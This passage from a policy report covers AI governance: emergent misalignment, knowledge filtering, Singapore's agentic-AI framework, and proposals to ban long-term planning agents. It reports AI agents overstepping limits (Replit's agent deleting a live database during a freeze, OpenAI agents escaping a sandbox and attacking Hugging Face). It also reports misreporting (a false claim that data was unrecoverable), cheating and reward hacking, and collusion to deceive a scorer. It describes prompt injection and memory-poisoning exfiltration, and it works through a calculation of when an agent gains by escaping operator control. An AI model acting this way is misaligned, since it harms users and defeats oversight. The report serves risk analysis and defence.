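| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Near zero | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The result in the last row changes the conclusion of the original experiment, in which the teaching requests had seemed to prevent the problem. Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. In one test, the team trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. Repeating that prompt later made about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful, even though GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself. When another model had written them, the figure was about 22%.

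These cues would be rare in a general chatbot but routine in a narrow product. A coding assistant handles code all day, so the fault is least likely to appear when it is tested with ordinary questions. Testers should instead ask the model unrelated questions within the product's normal instructions and format.

The good chats in the third row cut the rate to a small fraction of what remained after mixing the data. But quick recoveries can be misleading, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

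These findings matter for honest companies as well as malicious ones, because a firm's records may contain careless code or wrong advice. But there is still little evidence about accidental cases, because most of the experiments used data that researchers had deliberately made bad, often with another model's help.

### Removing knowledge, and getting it back

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods for removing knowledge from a finished model. They therefore trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and filtered the training data for some of them, leaving out documents that contained terms linked to biological weapons. The filter removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general subjects but did no better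 than chance on one kind of test about dangerous biology.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not weaken the filter's effect, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

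Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore find what its training left out. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the tested combinations of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together.

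A filter that drops whole documents also discards the useful text in them, and it misses unwanted sentences in the documents it keeps. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss elsewhere. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computation.

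*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) addresses texts that a filter fails to recognise. Its method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, lets texts recognised as being on that subject change only that part, and sets it to zero after training. Unrecognised texts on the subject also tend to change mostly the reserved part, so labelling mistakes do less damage. A small model trained this way on Wikipedia needed 92 million tokens of retraining to regain its knowledge of biology, compared with 13 million when a standard method was used to remove that knowledge after training. A strictly filtered model also needed 92 million tokens, but it kept less of its other knowledge.

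*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests the newest method, which filters out medical documents and also regularly takes training steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. With filtering alone, a model of about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after 0.1 million tokens of medical retraining. Adding the suppression steps raised this to 2.1 million, about twenty times as many but still only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. Shilov's team also counted the tokens needed to catch up, but it used a smaller model, different texts and biology instead of medicine, so its totals are not directly comparable. O'Brien's team instead measured the models' test scores after retraining.

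Filtering is therefore the best-supported way to keep a specified subject out of a model, although the largest model in these experiments was very small by current standards. It is much less suited to confining a model to one purpose, because the developer would have to list everything else the model might do. Filtering also works only if the texts to be removed are recognisable. Virology texts can be recognised by their vocabulary, but ranking job applicants requires only ordinary reading and comparison, which the model needs for almost any office task.

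### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Starting with a small model avoids having to remove anything, but the model may never learn the task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) demonstrated this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with an artificial puzzle. A network received a string of ones and zeros and had to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Four easy tasks each used a separate set of four positions, and the hard task used all 16.

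The hard task becomes simple for a network that has learned the easy ones. For example, if the four groups are odd, even, odd and odd, three groups are odd, so the total is odd. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one. When the team trained another 40 on the hard task alone, none learned it within two billion examples.

Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle contrived and note that a self-driving car does not need training on a broad collection of text. But the result offers one reason why the best programming models can also answer questions about Roman history. Some narrow skills may build on simpler ones that a developer would not think to cover in a narrow dataset.

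A developer could instead train a broad model and cut it down. This is difficult because networks do not store each skill in its own place. When the team removed the neurons that mattered least to one puzzle task, they could often still recover some of an unrelated task. It helped to train the network further on the wanted task with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights:

total penalty = λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron)

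The sum runs over all the neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neurons that contribute little to the wanted task shrink towards zero, so the developer can delete entire neurons. Afterwards, the team could no longer recover the unrelated task.

They then deleted neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in Python code. For a given model size and amount of data, deleting neurons and retraining gave better results than training a new model or training one to imitate a larger model. After retraining, however, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, so the team had not found a separate set of Python neurons. They also did not test what else the smaller models could still do. The experiment is good evidence that shrinking an existing model saves data and computing power, but it does not show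 that the smaller model is narrow.

### Whether narrow systems can compete

A safe narrow model will not help much if customers prefer general ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that customers need not prefer them, because many AI services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources, could together supply whatever a general agent could. These services could also develop new ones as people needed them. He allowed that a service might need broad knowledge, as a translation program does, while still doing only one job.

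The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool that only advises must wait for a person to act, so a competitor whose system acts by itself will be faster and cheaper. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

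Drexler and Branwen are partly arguing about different things. Drexler's services are limited to certain tasks, while Branwen's agents are defined by acting and learning for themselves. A share-trading program can be a narrow agent, and a chatbot without tools is general but passive. So evidence that broad models do well does not by itself prove Branwen right.

Hurricane forecasting supports Drexler's view. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's specialised model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry found that up to 6 September it had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the center's official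 forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Forecasting suits a narrow tool because records are plentiful, forecasts can soon be checked and the model cannot learn more by acting on the storm. However, DeepMind said in 2025 that it had trained its cyclone model on worldwide weather as well as past cyclones, so a narrow product benefited from fairly broad data.

Protein design is a more mixed case. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general models could design proteins, a task usually done by specialised biology models, by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Drexler could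 point out that bounded services did part of the work, and Branwen that a general system directed them. The result does not show that either kind of model would have done better alone.

Robotics has moved towards general models. Laboratories used to train a separate network for each robot, covering only a few skills. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled data from 22 types of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. Where data were plentiful, the pool didn't help a model of the same size, but it did help a much larger one. Newer robot models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0 and DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, start from networks that have already learned from images and text, because homes and warehouses contain too many objects and situations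 for anyone to collect examples of each.

Narrow models therefore seem likely to last where data are plentiful and the task is fixed. Where tasks vary or data are scarce, developers have good reason to start from a general model and sell it for one purpose. Regulators will probably see many of these general models marketed as narrow products.

### What a regulator may infer from the label

A "for this purpose only" label identifies the use for which the maker accepts responsibility, which matters under purpose-based laws such as the EU AI Act, but it is not evidence about what the model can do. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of a fine-tuned language model conflict with the established way of managing the risks of medical products in Europe, in which the maker defines, estimates and reduces each risk.

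What a regulator may conclude depends on how the maker narrowed the model:

| Method | Reasonable inference, if tests support it | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The product usually refuses other requests | Reworded requests, and who can change the instructions |
| Fine-tuning | The product does the stated task well | Unrelated questions in the product's normal format |
| Filtering | The model knows little about the named subject | Its answers when a prompt or search supplies the facts |
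| Small model trained from scratch | The model lacks skills that its data could not teach | The training data themselves |

All four inferences depend on who has access to the weights. If the maker keeps the weights private, outsiders can retrain the model only as far as the maker allows. If it publishes them, a regulator should assume that someone will remove the instructions and retrain the model, and should ask how much data and computing power it would take to restore the missing skill.

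The form of a system's output can be better evidence of how narrow the system is than its label. A program that can return only a storm's position and strength cannot give medical advice, whatever its network contains. A developer can restrict a general model in the same way, with ordinary software that an inspector can read. For example, a recruiting tool could discard everything the model produces except a score from 1 to 10 for each CV. The model could not then send emails or write malware through that tool, though it could still score one group of applicants unfairly. This approach works only for tasks with simple outputs. An assistant that drafts letters must be free to write almost any sentence, so its developer has to rely on the weaker evidence from refusals and tests.

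## Software agents with tools: Singapore's framework

Companies buy software agents because they can do a wide range of things, unlike a recruiting tool that can only score CVs. An agent can open files, send emails, run code and change databases, and it chooses many of its own steps. In January 2026 Singapore launched voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, describes the guidance as a "living document". The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote it, issued version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's note, lists the main additions as case studies and advice on groups of agents, agents from outside suppliers and people's tendency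 to over-trust automation.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by surrounding it with software that treats some of that text as commands. Suppose an employee asks an IT agent to restore access to a shared folder:

1. The software sends the model its standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs it needs.
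2. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here it might name a tool that looks up permissions and supply the employee's username.
3. The software checks the call, then runs the tool or refuses.
4. The software adds the result to the text the model has already received and sends it all back.
5. The model outputs another tool call or a final answer.

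The cycle can repeat hundreds of times, so small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will finish a 50-step task correctly about 60% of the time (0.99^50).

The agent can affect the world only through step 3, so ordinary code can block a command there, as a run-time monitor does on an aircraft. Step 4 is a weak point because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input, including any instructions a stranger has hidden in an email or web page. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a model has no fully reliable way to separate its user's instructions from text it was only supposed to read.

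### Action space and autonomy

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates what an agent can do from how far it decides what to do. The first is its action space, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. The second is its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how often a person must approve a step. The framework illustrates the difference with an agent for software engineers:

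| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists files, but needs approval to open one | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to find a fault, but cannot change anything | Browses, writes code, tests it and releases it |

The distinction is useful because a company can adjust one without the other. If engineers cannot keep up with approval requests, the company can let the agent work alone but take away its write access.

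An agent's action space depends more on what its tools can do than on how many it has. A single tool that runs any command on a computer allows more actions than fifty tools that each look up one kind of record. IMDA singles out "computer use" agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard and so can do almost anything a person could do at the same machine.

### The table of factors

The framework's central tool is a table of factors that raise either the severity of a harm or its likelihood. This version separates read or write access from the range of actions, which IMDA treats as one factor:

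| Raises | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Domain | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Severity | Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| Severity | Access to external systems | Uses internal or isolated tools | Sends data to other companies' systems |
| Severity | Read or write access | Can read a database | Can change it |
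| Severity | Range of actions | Has a few predefined tools | Controls a whole computer |
| Severity | Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails outsiders |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Lists action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | Reads documents kept by trusted staff | Reads the open web |
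| Likelihood | Third-party supply | Built and run in-house | Supplied by a vendor that discloses little |
| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent works through a sequence | Several agents decide together or hand over work |

External systems appear twice because a connection to them can both leak data and let attacks in. Autonomy and task complexity resemble underspecification and long-term planning, two characteristics on Chan and colleagues' list. System complexity covers failures that no single agent would produce, such as learned collusion between pricing agents.

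The table has no weights or thresholds, so two companies could examine the same agent and reach different conclusions. It also lists the factors separately, although some are much more dangerous in combination. Suppose an agent can read customer records, receive emails from strangers and send messages. A stranger can then email it instructions to send out the records. If the company removes any one of those three abilities, this attack fails. The programmer Simon Willison named the combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Read-only access to the web may be enough in place of the ability to send messages, because an agent can leak data by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

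IMDA addresses combinations of risk factors in the text beside the table, where it recommends taint tracing. Engineers mark every source of untrusted data and follow the data through the system to find which actions it could influence. For agents that handle both sensitive data and outside messages, taint tracing is probably more useful than rating each factor on its own.

### From factors to requirements

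Most of the factors lead to a condition an inspector can check. The first is least access, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs. For example, a coding assistant that already has current documentation may not need a web search tool.

The second is a separate identity. Each agent should have its own account, tied to a person or department accountable for it, and no more permissions than the person it acts for. An agent that uses an employee's login can do everything that employee can do, and the records cannot show which of them took a given action.

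A payroll agent built by Terminal 3, a company in Hong Kong, combines the two. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that names the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Separate secure hardware holds the salaries and account numbers, and the agent receives only reference codes, so it cannot leak the account numbers. The hardware also blocks anything outside the authorisation. The maximum transfer works like the cap in the invoice example.

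Third, IMDA would require approval before high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual actions such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. If the approver is unavailable, the software should refuse the action.

Approval rules need to be written carefully because a permission tied to a command's text is weaker than one tied to its effects. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files freely but asks before changing them, and that permission lasts for one session. A developer can also permanently approve a type of command, such as one that downloads documentation. A later command that begins with the same words might write an unexpected file to the computer, so CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when a familiar command looks suspicious.

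Testing has to cover the agent's whole sequence of steps as well as its final answer. When the consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments, its testers logged in to seven accounts with different access rights. They asked increasingly indirect questions about business areas closed to each account, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. In another trial, by Google and the Singapore government, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. Its logged reasoning sometimes included the assumption that it had to use all the information it had received.

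Gradual release limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, started in October 2025 by giving coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging and tested its safeguards before extending the agents to other agencies. Logs should record every action, and nobody should be able to delete them. Changes to the model or its tools should trigger a review, which should be more thorough for a new model than for a small change of wording.

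### Dayos and its IT tickets

The framework's clearest example of sorting actions by risk comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells an agent platform and used it to replace its own IT ticketing system. Before launch, it scored every type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Can someone undo the action? Is it realistic for a person to review each step? It then divided the tickets into three tiers:

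| Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms |
| 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
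| 10% | High severity, hard to reverse | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A reviewer checks a selection of the automated tickets every two weeks. Suppose the company gets 1,000 tickets a month, so the agent closes about 300 alone in two weeks, and it gets three of them wrong. A reviewer who samples 30 at random has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three. The reviewer would find a common fault quickly but could miss a rare one for months.

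The tiers let engineers focus on the requests that most need review. They examine 300 proposals a month instead of 1,000 and spend no time on status questions. But the first, automated tier seems too broad. A company can reverse a password reset in a minute, but it cannot undo the theft of whatever an impostor copied in the meantime. Criminals already obtain passwords by impersonating employees to human help desks, and asking the user to confirm the fix gives no protection when the user is the impostor. A test of reversibility should therefore cover an action's consequences as well as the action itself. The automated tier also includes access requests, although the agent is not allowed to change permissions, and the published case does not explain how Dayos distinguishes the two.

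The agent also reads each ticket and decides how urgent and complex it is. If it mistakes a security change for a routine request, the tiers protect the company only if the agent's account lacks permission to make security changes. A driverless car has the same weakness when it must recognise a closed lane to avoid it.

Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study includes no error rate from before or after the change. Dayos has a commercial interest in the example, and a press release carried by CIO Dive (2026) presented the company as one of the framework's 14 industry case studies.

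### Why instructions are weaker than permissions

To stop an agent from deleting files, an organisation can either write "never delete files without asking" in the agent's instructions or give the agent an account that cannot delete files. Singapore's guidance strongly favours the second approach. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), on OpenClaw, explains the reasons most clearly.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, released in November 2025, that people command through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. By default it has the same access as the user account that installed it, including to stored passwords and keys. In a shared Slack channel, it may follow instructions from anyone present. By mid-February 2026, researchers had found 824 malicious add-ons in its public marketplace. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 related security flaws, over 100 of them high-severity.

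According to the case study, written instructions may be "bypassed or 'forgotten'". A model receives its instructions as text alongside other text, so it may follow an attacker's text instead. When a long task produces more text than the model can take in, the software often replaces the earlier part with a summary, which may omit an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described this happening to her. She had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

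The same problem can develop more slowly through an agent's memory. In an example from IMDA, an attacker gets two instructions into the agent's long-term memory on different days: to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and to copy any such collection to an external backup. Each looks harmless, but when the agent next prepares a report, it sends the company's data to the attacker. If the agent's network connection permits only approved destinations, the copy fails, whatever is in the memory. Restarting a compromised agent is not enough, because the instructions can remain in its long-term memory. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, from Singapore's cyber security agency (CSA), recommends rebuilding the agent from a known clean state and extending the recovery to its memory.

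Instructions do have some effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured it with 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. With no rule against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for example by searching the web for published solutions. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more with instructions than without them. The type of cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. A reduction of three-quarters is far too little when the forbidden action is deleting a customer database, though it would be excellent for a matter of style. Blocking the models' internet connection would have stopped the web searches altogether.

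IMDA still sees a use for model-based filters in tasks that fixed rules cannot handle, such as detecting harmful content. It also recommends keeping the off switch, network rules and logs in a separate system that the agent cannot alter. Organisations should then deliberately try forbidden actions as a test. Such a test would have exposed Knight Capital's unconnected position limit.

### A deleted database

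In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then falsely wrote that he could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

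Under Singapore's table, this arrangement would have rated as risky on several counts. The agent could write to a live database, the deletion seemed hard to reverse, and the agent chose its own steps. The freeze was only an instruction, with no technical control to enforce it. Replit's remedy, a separate development database, applies the principle of least access, and Dayos does not let its agent release to live systems at all. Either measure would have prevented the deletion without anyone working out why the model ignored the freeze.

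The false report about recovery is a different kind of failure, and it could have led Lemkin to give up on data that still existed. People dealing with an incident therefore need logs and backups that they can check without relying on the agent's account.

### A sandbox that did not hold

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is much harder for the framework to handle. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym in a sandbox meant to have no connection to outside systems when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents attacked Hugging Face to try to find the answers to the test, according to InternetUA's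 *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The limit here was the kind Singapore recommends, enforced by the system rather than by instructions. On paper, it put the agents at the safe end of both rows about external systems. The agents would have scored high on autonomy and system complexity, but a risk assessor who trusted the sandbox could reasonably have judged that even a badly behaved agent would do little damage.

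The OpenClaw guidance anticipates part of this, warning that common forms of isolation can fail without further safeguards and recommending deliberate attempts to break the restrictions. But the people making those attempts have to be as skilled as the agent. If an ordinary IT team fails to escape a sandbox, that doesn't show the sandbox would hold a more skilled agent. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, which is also a way to escape a sandbox. So an assessor does need to know something about the model, as Sharkey and colleagues' point about reachable capabilities implies.

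### The missing row

The table does not cover the model's own tendencies, so two agents with the same tools, data and approvals would receive the same rating even if one cheated far more often.

These differences can be very large. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, nearly 80 times as often. Models from the same company can also differ widely, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. A company could therefore change its agent's risk severalfold by switching models, without changing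 any row in the table.

The exact rates will not carry over to a company's own tasks. Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample, and Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for its public tests itself. One score cannot represent all of a model's tendencies, because Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection. But sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

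British government tests suggest that the problem is widespread. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because that model can miss cases.

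IMDA could reply that limits on actions work whatever the model's tendencies are, and that tendencies are hard to measure because some models can recognise a test. Such limits do reduce severity, since an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them. But half of the table is supposed to estimate how often things go wrong, which depends partly on the model's behaviour. The EU's Code of Practice already lists propensities as a source of risk. Singapore could add a row for the model's measured behaviour with similar tools, and have companies repeat the measurement when they change models. Companies could do this during the testing and model-update reviews that the framework already recommends.

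A model's tendencies can also depend on the behaviour of the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents shared a record of their work, and some learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of those, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

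These results support the framework's treatment of system complexity as a risk factor and its advice to limit the memory that agents share. They cast some doubt on its suggestion that agents monitor other agents, because a monitor that rejects a bad solution but leaves it in the shared record may help to spread it. A company needs to keep such records for its investigators, but in a place the agents cannot read.

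### Approval by habit

Approval protects a company only if the approver would notice a bad request. Someone who has approved 200 good requests has little reason to read the next one closely. IMDA acknowledges this problem and recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. Very few rejections or very short reviews may mean people are approving by habit.

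Researchers have measured this problem for longer in medicine than in software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, which is how people learn to dismiss them. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced radiologists did so less than half the time.

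Evidence on software agents suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. It also reported that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. However, most requests may have deserved approval, and the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been replacing routine approvals with closer attention at certain moments, which could be an improvement.

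A low rejection rate is therefore ambiguous. Suppose two teams of engineers each review 300 proposals a month and reject three. The first team's agent made three bad proposals, and the team caught them all. The second team's agent made 15, and the team missed 12. Both teams have a rejection rate of 1%. A company could tell the two teams apart by occasionally inserting proposals it knows to be wrong, using software to prevent them from running, and counting how many the engineers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags.

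Approvers may also face requests designed to mislead them. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests in which agents took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. IMDA sensibly advises keeping approval requests short and clear, but an agent's own summary is weak evidence of what it is about to do. Ordinary software should supply the essential facts, such as the number of records a command will delete or the account that will receive a payment.

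Fewer approval requests would also help. GovTech found that approving requests tired its developers, so it let them run agents in sandboxes where some commands need no permission. This is a good trade-off for commands that cannot affect anything outside the sandbox, provided that someone competent has tested the sandbox.

### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent can assess its own data and permissions, but it depends on the supplier for much of the other information it needs, and suppliers disclose little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It looked in public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent, and found nothing for 17% of all entries and 56% of the entries on safety (135 of 240). Developers had published safety evaluations of the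 agent itself for only four of the 30. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute because it leaves out the tools, memory and permissions that the developer has added.

Nearly all of the 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a fault in one family could affect many products at once. The AI Agent Index website adds that browser-based agents offered limited opportunities to intervene during a task. These figures measure disclosure, not safety, because the team ran no tests and a developer may do careful work that it keeps private. The team did give every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), also found plentiful information on what agents can do and little on managing their risks.

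IMDA tells buyers to demand better disclosure or to restrict what a poorly documented agent can access. A bank may have the bargaining power to get that disclosure from a supplier, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard contract, so restricting access is more realistic for it.

Singapore's case studies describe what individual companies did, and the companies that volunteered were probably among the more careful, so the studies do not establish whether the framework has made agents safer. Measuring its effect would require comparing harmful actions per thousand tasks in similar organisations that did and did not adopt the controls, or in the same organisation before and after adopting them.

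Public incident records cannot supply those rates. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the research group METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports and classifies 3.4% of them as severe. Neither records how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so a rising count could mean that agents are getting worse or only that more people use them. A company that follows IMDA's advice on logging already has counts of both incidents and trouble-free tasks for its own agents. If Singapore asked the companies in its case studies to publish these counts in a common format, it could begin to find out which of its recommendations work.

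## Proposals to ban or license models by their properties

Singapore's framework assumes that a company will deploy an agent and advises it on how to limit the harm. Some researchers and lawmakers think that certain systems would be too dangerous for this approach, because nobody could test them safely or be confident that the limits would hold. They want governments to forbid developers to build such systems or to require permission before release. Such a law has to name the property that makes a system too dangerous, and regulators must be able to measure that property.

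### The case against long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed banning sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. Chan and colleagues list long-term planning among the characteristics that make a system more agentic.

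Cohen and colleagues' main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. People might give the reward when they like the system's work and withhold it when they don't. A system that plans to collect as much reward as possible could do better work, but it could also take control of the reward so that nobody can withhold it. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control. For instance, an agent told to maximise a company's profit over ten years will earn less if someone switches it off in the second year, so it has a reason to prevent that.

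They would therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. Developers would also have to report to regulators, who could then intervene before anyone finished a prohibited system.

### An invented example: when resisting control pays

Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a day, and on each day there is a 0.1% chance that its operators shut it down for good. If it accepts this and plans n days ahead, it can expect

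expected reward = 0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999ⁿ

If a model escapes its operators' control, it collects all n units of reward. If it tries and fails, it gets nothing. It does better by trying when its chance of success is greater than the expected reward for not trying divided by n.

| Days the agent plans ahead | Expected reward under human control | Chance of success that makes escape worthwhile |
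|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | Above 99% |
| 1,000 | 632 | Above 63% |
| 10,000 | 999 | Above 10% |

The length of an agent's plan determines its incentive to escape, and the agent's capability determines its chance of success. A weak agent with a 1% chance would not try in any of these cases, which supports banning only agents that are both far-sighted and capable.

As a milder remedy, developers could try to build short-sighted agents, although these would be less useful for long projects. In the example, if the agent values each day's reward 1% less than the previous day's, the required chance of success stays at about 91% or more, however far ahead it plans.

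### Do the premises hold?

The case for a ban rests on five claims:

- training can produce a system that pursues reward, or some other goal, over a long period;
- such a system achieves more if people cannot interfere;
- a capable enough system will find an opportunity to stop them;
- tests will not reveal the danger in advance;
- controls on resources can prevent anyone from building such a system.

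The claim about interference follows almost directly from the definition, except for short-sighted agents. It is less certain that training produces agents that fit the definition. A model may learn habits that earned reward in training without treating reward as a goal. But a model that accidentally acquired some other long-term goal would have the same reason to avoid being switched off.

The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that agents will take extreme measures to score well. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions. But they were trying to complete one assignment, which is very different from a years-long plan to remove people from decision-making.

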